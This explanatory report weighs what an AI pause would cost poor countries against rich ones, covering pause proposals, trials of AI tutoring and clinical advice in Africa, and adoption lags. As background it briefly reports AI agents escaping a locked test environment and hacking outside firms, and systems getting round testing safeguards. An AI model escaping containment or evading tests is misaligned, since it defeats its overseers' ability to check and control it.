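# Who Bears the Costs of an AI Pause: Rich and Poor Countries Compared

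## What would an AI pause stop, and which countries would it bind?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to building AI more capable than a set level. Several governments could agree on one, or a powerful state could impose it. A slowdown is a milder measure in which developers deliberately reduce the pace of progress without stopping. Its advocates in 2026 often call this pacing. Both measures target frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building better ones. A few firms, nearly all American or Chinese, do that work. Other countries buy or copy the models these firms build, or do without them.

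The idea of an AI pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model (Fortune, 2023).

Delaying frontier AI would delay its benefits and harms, which would fall unevenly on rich and poor countries. The World Bank classifies countries every July by gross national income per person. In its July 2025 list, low income meant $1,135 a year or less, lower-middle income ran up to $4,495, upper-middle income ran up to $13,935, and high income was anything above that. Here, "poor countries" means the low-income and lower-middle-income groups. Uganda and Mozambique are low-income, while India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Kenya are lower-middle-income. China was near the top of the upper-middle-income group.

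### Training a model and using one

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers process trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks. Once training ends, people can use the model to answer questions. Training and use both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips, but in very different amounts and places.

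A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and using the model takes two. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and a 1,000-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁴. The training run therefore takes as much computation as about 30 billion answers. Training at this scale happens over weeks or months in a few enormous data centres, where an inspector could find it, while people can use the model anywhere with a phone signal.

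Because of that difference, many pause proposals rest on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, which brings extra duties. A pause would instead forbid training past the threshold. A fixed threshold permits more capable models each year unless someone lowers it, because better algorithms let a smaller training run reach the same ability.

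How far a rule can reach also depends on whether a model is closed or open-weight. Firms keep closed models on their own servers and sell access, while anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. Developers can fix or restrict a closed model after release, but, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out, they have very little control over how people use an open one. A government could order a company to switch off a service in Nairobi, but it could not easily retrieve a model already downloaded to a laptop there.

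### Four measures that share a name

People use the word "pause" for at least four different things. They differ most in what would happen to the tools people already have.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Whom it binds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training above a threshold | New training runs beyond a set amount of compute | Use of existing models, smaller training runs, most applied work | Countries with the largest data centres, today chiefly the United States and China |
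| Slower pace set by the leading firms | Nothing outright; new models wait for safety work and outside checks | Training, research and sales | The leading firms, and their home governments if law backs the pace |
| Ban on superintelligence | Attempts to build AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks | Models below that level, including better ones than today's | The few firms near that level, and later any state that could try |
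| Halt to deployment as well | Training, plus the release of new models and perhaps the sale of current ones | Open-weight copies that users already hold | Every country where people use the models |

A training halt would bind few countries at first, but more if it lasted, because chips get cheaper and spread. If Kenya or Bangladesh could host a data centre large enough for the halted training in 2035, a treaty that left them out in 2027 would no longer cover every country able to do it, and the big powers would want them to sign.

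Pacing is harder to define. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Firms would take longer over each step, and outsiders would check that they had. How much longer would depend on what the checks find. A poor country could get a model some months later, or the delay could be too small to notice.

The best-known call for a superintelligence ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, which more than 800 people signed. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) describes it as urging a moratorium on AI that surpasses human intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports the statement, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety, according to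 The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Nobody can be certain before a training run whether the resulting system will surpass human intelligence, so an enforceable ban would probably need a cruder proxy, such as a compute threshold or a prohibition on particular methods.

Only the deployment halt could take something away from a poor country on the day it began. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, already advocates a milder version. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called for every country to require licences before development and again before release, and to shut out firms that fail basic safety requirements. Each government would apply such a rule at its own border, so a poor country could impose a deployment halt on itself without a treaty.

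### The proposals of 2026

The idea of a pause came back because AI systems began to do much of the work of building AI, and some of them broke out of tests. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

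The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It would delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its terms are closer to a slowdown than to the temporary pause of frontier research by the United States and China that Semafor described. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, and hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* compares the plan to an arms control deal under which research on controlling AI continues.

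Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought. Compute may keep growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that more compute is good if the countries coordinate and prepare in advance to destroy each other's compute should the deal break down. During the 2030s, more and more countries would own enough compute to matter. Forethought sees this as dangerous because a single cheat could combine the accumulated chips with the forbidden algorithms and reach superintelligence within a week.

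The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July and asked for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that its signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. They did not demand a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from frontier companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

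Amodei went further on 12 September. In 2023, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls, he saw little sense in a slowdown, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers spent it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

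1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify it.

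Other company heads expressed support within days. Gibson (2026) reported their support on 14 September in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Karpf (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX among those who responded favourably in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race and should not be the one to set its speed. Whether a pause would lock in that lead is a separate dispute.

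In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI with little human involvement), and pacing itself. He would keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei backs to that end, one of them on chip security. So even a slowdown that binds only American developers can come with trade rules that affect other countries.

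The United Nations warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI on 14 September (Digital Journal, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). A week later, as the General Assembly opened, a UN-backed scientific panel said current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal by national leaders. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that had got round testing safeguards. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries and the European Commission were represented. The leaders asked for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes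 frontier AI control call*, 2026). Mandatory testing is not a pause, though a failed test could hold a model back.

On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council the following day. In a statement on the 24th, Aguirre asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, which would be closer to a real pause.

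On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's alternative, a one-page White House accord that he called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. All six signatories are American, and so much frontier AI comes from them that a pause without US participation would leave out most of the development it was meant to stop.

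The broadest demand came from civil society organisations and experts, more than 60 of whom called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, announced on 9 October that it had joined the call, in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The call therefore had support within a lower-middle-income country, though not necessarily from its government.

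These proposals imply very different delays. The 2023 letter asked for six months, Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and Plan A puts superintelligence off until 2040. An estimate of what a pause would cost poor countries means little without an assumed length.

### What a cost is measured against

The cost of a pause depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. If AI would have progressed safely, a pause delays better medicines, cheaper services and higher incomes. If AI would have caused harm, a pause delays or prevents that harm. Amodei describes both possibilities in a single essay. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, but he also fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

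The two can go into one sum. Let *G* be what a country loses from the delay if progress would have been safe, *H* the damage that the pause spares it if progress would have been harmful, and *p* the probability of the harmful case. The expected cost of the pause to that country is then

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *H*

A positive result means that the country loses on balance. With invented values of 10 for *G*, 40 for *H* and 10% for *p*, the cost is 9 minus 4, or 5. If *p* is 30% instead, the cost is 7 minus 12, which is a gain of 5. Two people who agree on *G* and *H* can therefore still disagree about a pause if they estimate *p* differently. Rich and poor countries face much the same *p* because they face the same AI frontier, but their *G* and *H* can differ a great deal.

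*H* depends on whether a pause gives researchers time to fix the fault, which would spare a country the whole disaster, or merely postpones the disaster, which would spare it harm only during the delay. *H* also depends on whether the deal holds. If it collapses, a poor country will have waited for its medicines and suffered the harm anyway, possibly in a worse form if Forethought is right about the accumulated chips and algorithms.

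Both baselines include some rules. Firms already hold some models back for testing, and the White House accord commits its signatories to do slightly more of this. Only delay beyond what firms would have accepted anyway counts as a cost of the pause.

### How a pause reaches a country that builds no frontier AI

Malawi trains no frontier models, so a halt to training would stop nothing inside its borders. The halt would still affect Malawi, most directly by delaying new AI tools. A nurse or teacher who uses a chatbot would wait longer for the next version, which might handle Chichewa better. They would keep the current version unless deployment were halted too.

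AI firms cut prices when newer models make older ones less attractive and when engineers find cheaper ways to run the same model. A training halt would reduce the first kind of price cut but would not prevent the second. Engineers who could no longer build larger models might even put more work into making existing ones cheaper. For users with little money, lower prices could matter more than a more capable model.

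Medicines take longer to reach people. AI may help scientists find a promising molecule sooner, but the drug must still be tested, approved, manufactured and bought. A year's delay in discovery can delay the drug's arrival at a clinic in Kampala by a year, or make no difference there if other holdups would have kept it from arriving sooner anyway.

A pause could help or hurt poorer countries' exports. Several of them, India most of all, earn export income from call centres, bookkeeping and programming, and more capable AI could take over some of those contracts. A pause would delay that. But data centres need copper, and Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo sell a lot of it, so they would lose some orders if a pause slowed construction.

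The effect on investment in poorer countries is hard to predict. Investors might move money from American data centres to Lagos or Dhaka. But AI firms make up a large part of the value of the world's stock markets, and a sudden halt could frighten investors, who tend to pull out of poorer countries first.

The last channel is power. More capable AI could give the states that control it military and commercial advantages over those that do not, and a pause would keep the gap between them roughly the same. Someone would also have to decide what counts as dangerous, who may build AI after the pause ends, and on what terms others get access. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, refers to AI that is "widely available to all". A country with no frontier firm and no large data centre has little leverage over how others define that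 phrase, unless its signature is needed for the pause.

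## What do people in poor countries gain from the AI that already exists?

How much a nurse in Malawi loses by waiting for a better chatbot depends on how much chatbots help nurses. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI tools on pupils, patients, farmers and small businesses in several poor countries. The most reliable of these tests are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the tool and compare them with those who don't. So far, pupils have gained a good deal from AI tutoring, but researchers have found little evidence that AI tools benefit patients.

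### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions, where they practised English with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in pairs, sharing a computer. Teachers supplied an opening prompt and kept the pairs on task. Copilot was free and ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. Of the 1,328 volunteers, 657 got a place by lottery and the other 671 continued with their ordinary lessons.

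The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, computing and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English part. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th. The winners also scored 0.21 higher on their school's own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. The programme cost about $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would have cost about $9.

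De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. They assume that a year in a Nigerian school adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so even a moderate gain converts to many years. They also estimate a return of at least $161 for each dollar spent, but only by assuming that six weeks of sessions raise a pupil's wages for 40 years.

The control group got no extra sessions, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from up to 18 additional hours of supervised English. The researchers doubt that the extra hours explain it, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. The final test was also missed by 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of those without. The effect stays above zero after a cautious correction for this dropout, but excluding the largest school halves it to 0.16.

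A newer trial, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), avoids the problem of extra time. It ran between October and December 2025 with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in half of their normal maths lessons, again with two pupils to a device, and the other half had only standard lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and an outside firm set the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the standard classes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution, though it had registered its analysis plan in advance. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economic experiments, 1,637 pupils took the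 final test, and dropout was not linked to the use of Gemini.

Stronger pupils gained more in both countries. In Sierra Leone, the benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior skill in maths. At that rate, a pupil about 1.3 standard deviations below the average would have gained nothing. In Benin City, pupils from better-off homes also gained more from the sessions, perhaps because some of the poorer ones had hardly used a computer before. De Simone and colleagues also cite a Turkish study in which chatbots harmed learning when pupils relied on them for answers.

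### Clinical advice in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have completed a three-year diploma and an internship but are not doctors. In January 2025 Penda launched a new version of AI Consult, a program that checks an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. After a red light, the officer must read a warning before continuing. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then eight months old.

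*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI program. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or for Penda, which runs the clinics. Independent doctors who read the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when Penda telephoned patients, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

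A smaller but stricter study at the same network then measured whether patients recovered. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days between April and July 2025. The model was still GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how the two groups' patients were spread across clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with AI Consult making no difference.

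Officers with the program did write better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Their patients spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. But the officers identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. The model's fees were four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify the price. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

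A study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why notes can improve without patients getting healthier. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics between January and May 2025. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan, and revised it after reading advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately, gave the actual treatment, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

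The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the model's advice, and said after 95% of visits that it had helped them give better care. The doctors, however, had found errors in 64% of the original plans and judged the revised ones hardly better. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, but diagnoses did not improve, and useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The health workers added 27 anaemia tests on the model's advice, only one of which came back positive. The advice also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

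Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to senior doctors who had never met them. The share of plans in which these doctors found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The doctors who had examined the patients saw no clear improvement in the same cases. The senior doctors may have known more, especially about the long-term risks of high blood pressure. Even so, the finding weakens the first Penda study, whose main results also came from doctors reading notes.

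### Business advice, weather forecasts and simple phones

Small businesses have had mixed results. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, its first full assessment of AI in low- and middle-income countries, describes an AI assistant that advised Kenyan business owners over WhatsApp on stock, customers and marketing. Only owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to take and applying it. As in the tutoring trials, the tool widened the gap between its users, leaving the weaker businesses that most needed help further behind.

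AI weather forecasts look more promising for farmers. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers used them to decide how much to plant and spend. Some raised their farm spending by as much as a third, and others saved as much as $560 each, according to the World Bank. These are the largest responses, not averages, and higher spending doesn't necessarily lead to higher earnings. Still, forecasts can help farmers invest more before a good season and avoid wasting seed before a bad one.

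Several other tools were built for cheap phones or weak connections:

- Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained almost a year of learning, at about $5 each.
- Nuru, an app that can run offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than government farm advisers did.
- PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers, went through a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities. Mothers who used it learned more and sought care more often.

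AI has also done worse than the methods it was meant to replace. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods. In another programme, an AI tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

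### Would a halt to training have taken these gains away?

The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4. If the firms had agreed, GPT-4 would have stayed on sale and the pupils of Benin City would have lost nothing. GPT-4o might have come out in November 2024 instead of May, but that would still have been two months before Penda launched the program that the researchers studied, so Penda's patients would probably have lost nothing either.

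A permanent halt from the same date would have mattered more.

| Tool and start of study or use | Model and release date | If firms had never trained anything stronger than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English tutoring in Benin City, June 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Unchanged |
| AI Consult in Nairobi, January 2025 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Possible with an older, perhaps slower model |
| Care plans in Kano, January 2025 | A large language model available by that month | Possible, perhaps with an older model |
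| Maths lessons in Sierra Leone, October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025; from 18 November, Gemini 3 Pro | These models would not exist, but an older one might have done much of the work |
| Weather forecasts in Telangana | A forecasting model, not a chatbot | Almost certainly unchanged |

Penda could probably have managed without GPT-4o. It had run an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, before GPT-4o existed. Officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The later version mainly changed when and how the advice appeared. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since advice that arrives after the officer has spoken to the patient is little use. Software without AI had helped too. In 2019 and 2020 Penda introduced simple decision trees, and during that period the share of care that followed national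 guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%.

The answer is less certain for Sierra Leone. GPT-4 raised English scores in Benin City by about as much as the two Gemini models raised maths scores in Port Loko, but the subjects, tests and amounts of extra teaching differed. Google switched models six weeks into the trial and did not compare the two.

A country's loss from a training halt is the difference between what the next model would have done and what the current one already does. Suppose a tool brings benefits worth *B*₀ a year with today's model and *B*₁ with the next, which would have been ready on the day the pause began. A training halt of *T* years then costs its users

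(*B*₁ − *B*₀) × *T*

If the pause also shuts down the current model, the loss is *B*₁ × *T*, the benefit of a newer model multiplied by the length of the pause. The trials estimate *B*₀, the benefit of the current model, which so far is considerable for pupils and close to zero for patients. None of them compared an old model with a new one, so *B*₁ − *B*₀ is unknown. Citing the Benin City result as the loss from a pause therefore confuses *B*₀ with *B*₁ − *B*₀, unless the pause would take Copilot out of the schools.

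Copilot could disappear from schools for other reasons. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini are closed models, and their owners can retire them or raise the price. Firms normally retire a model when they have a better one to sell, so a pause might keep old models in service longer. Penda is further protected because it designed AI Consult to work with any general model, including open-weight models, which their makers cannot withdraw.

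### The World Bank's case for small, adapted tools

The World Bank's report (2026) supports the view that poor countries can gain a great deal from AI without frontier models of their own. When it was released on 4 August, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said, "They do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits." The argument is that poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and training more takes decades. A modest tool that spreads some of their knowledge can therefore be worth more there than in a country where people can see a specialist.

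The report sets out three ways to benefit from AI, each needing more money and skill than the last. Countries can *adopt* existing tools, such as Copilot. They can *adapt* AI to local needs by connecting a model to local documents, training it further on local data, or delivering its advice by voice call to people who cannot read. Or they can *advance* the technology by building frontier models. Few countries can attempt this, since the biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The World Bank expects the largest benefits from adaptation.

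It supports its case for adaptation partly with examples of failure. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Vietnam because the patients were different. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was based on medical practice in richer countries. But adaptation can be difficult. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues wrote their instructions to the model specifically to discourage unnecessary testing, yet it still led health workers to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

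Much of what the World Bank counts as success with AI has little to do with frontier AI. The Bank's summary attributes the visible gains in public services largely to predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome or assigns a score rather than writing text. Kenya's courts, for example, use a predictive program to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. Training such a program takes a small fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs, and falls below every compute threshold under discussion.

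What holds poor countries back, in this account, is mostly outside the model. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, two-thirds lack consistent internet access, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Governments cite a shortage of skills and weak connections as the main obstacles in services that deal with the public, and poor data as the main one in their own offices. Businesses most often lack information and money. There is also little good evidence on which tools to buy: of all published articles on AI in health care, only 0.2% measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. A pause would leave every one of these obstacles in place, and governments could work on them while it lasted. (How fast people take up AI in the meantime, and at what price, is a separate matter.)

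A poor country may not need to build large models, but it still benefits when others do, so the World Bank's argument does not show that a pause would do it little harm. Developers usually make small language models by adapting larger ones, and the World Bank's report gives Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as examples of useful starting points. During a training halt, developers in Lagos could keep improving what they had built on these models, but they would get no stronger ones to build on. Even without a halt they may get fewer, because the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, which the World Bank calls a closing window.

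### What better models might add

People who expect large losses from a pause reply that the trials tested older models. GPT-4o was more than two years old when the Penda trial appeared in print at the end of June 2026. Newer models might work reliably in languages that older ones handle poorly, or give safe advice to someone with no expert nearby. If so, *B*₁ could be far larger than *B*₀, and the null results would be weak evidence about how much people would lose from a pause.

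The best support for this reply comes from Kano, where the model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. Because they could barely filter the advice, the quality of what they followed depended almost entirely on the model. Abaluck and colleagues then tested whether poor notes explained the bad suggestions by giving the model the doctor's own account of each patient's symptoms. Its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's. A model with better judgement might do more good in that clinic, but nobody has tried one there.

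The Penda trial, by contrast, suggests that how clinical officers used the AI's advice was a bigger problem than its quality. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice behind red lights and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, yet officers followed the advice in full only 20% of the time and in part another 57%. The experts thought that most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were wrong. Better advice would not have helped when an officer was going to ignore it. Korom and colleagues, whose team included OpenAI staff, had already argued that the main bottleneck in medical AI is putting it to use, and "no longer better models".

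Google and Fab AI want their tutor to help pupils who start behind, but they similarly do not expect greater accuracy or better explanations alone to achieve this. They suspect that low motivation and weak reading and computer skills hold those pupils back. De Simone and colleagues do expect progress in language models to make later versions of their programme more effective, though they did not test this.

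There is little evidence on how well AI works in local languages. Many governments name poor language support as an obstacle to using AI in public services, so better support would clearly be useful, but it need not come from frontier models. Developers in Southeast Asia built the SEA-LION models for the region's languages, and the World Bank notes that such models can sometimes outperform the largest global ones. The Benin City pupils were learning English, so their results don't show how well GPT-4 or any newer model would teach in Hausa. A trial that taught one class in Hausa with an old model and another with a new one would help show whether the newer model teaches better.

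*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Such a comparison can show which model answers best, but the evidence from Kano suggests that doctors may be too generous when they judge answers on paper. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record real consultations by Rwanda's community health workers, many of whom have no formal clinical training, and assess whether a model could have improved their decisions about treatment and referral. If newer models can stand in for an absent expert, these health workers and their patients would have the most to lose from a pause.

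## How long does new AI take to reach poor countries?

A pause can deprive Rwanda's community health workers only of AI that would have reached them during the pause. How much AI would have reached them depends on three delays. The availability delay ends when someone in the country can get a new model. The use delay ends when a large share of the population uses it. The production delay ends when farms, firms and clinics produce more, or do better work, because of it. Together, these delays make up the adoption lag, which is how many years a country trails the leading economies in using a technology productively.

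### Earlier technologies

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) studied 25 technologies in more than 130 countries over two centuries. It estimated how long each technology took to reach each country and how intensively people used it once it had spread. Poor countries used to get new technologies long after rich ones did, and now get them almost as soon, but they have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

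A poor country can get newer technologies with less delay and still fall further behind a rich one in how much it uses them. Suppose, for illustration, that tractors reach the poor country 30 years after the rich one, and computers only 10 years after. The poor country could still end up with half as many tractors per worker as the rich one but only a fifth as many computers.

The late arrival of new technologies in poor countries explains a significant part of the widening income gap between countries in the nineteenth century. The gap widened in the twentieth because poor countries used those technologies less once they had them. In an earlier version of their paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that late arrival and limited use together explain 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. That share comes from a model of growth, and poverty may be a cause of limited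 use as well as a result of it.

A one-year pause would make new AI arrive a year later everywhere. It would not directly change how much each country eventually uses it. Over the past century, how much countries used new technologies has mattered more than when those technologies arrived.

AI has become available in other countries with very little delay. Within a month of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the American share of its traffic had dropped from 70% to 25%. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries overtook high-income ones within six months and then accounted for about half of all visits. That is still less than their share of the world's population. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits.

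### How many people use AI now

The broadest estimates come from Microsoft, which divides the world into a Global North and a Global South. The first three rows below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row is from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), a newspaper report on Microsoft's next update.

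| Period | Users in the North | Users in the South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the North and the South grew in percentage points, and Microsoft calls it a widening divide. But use rose by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them barely changed. If use in the South keeps rising by nearly 3 percentage points a year, it will reach the North's early-2025 level towards the end of 2028, a delay of roughly three and a half years.

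The delay is longer in the poorest countries. For Microsoft's averages to add up, the South must contain about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so it includes many countries far richer than Malawi. Figures by income group are much more unequal. In 2025, about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. (The upper-middle figure may be low because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.)

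Microsoft's estimates are also least reliable in the poorest countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* explains that Microsoft can observe AI use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets. It scales up from this data using the number of desktop computers in each country and the ratio of mobile to desktop use, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025). This requires a large extrapolation in countries where nearly everyone goes online by phone. The method probably misses people who reach AI through WhatsApp or text messages, like the Kenyan business owners and Ghanaian pupils in the trials. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that it also captures Apple devices only partly and lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran.

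The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to its share of working-age people. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. A World Bank analysis republished by eTrade for all found that high-income countries averaged 2.02, while every other income group was below 1. These figures cover only Claude, so they leave out people who use only other AI products, such as ChatGPT.

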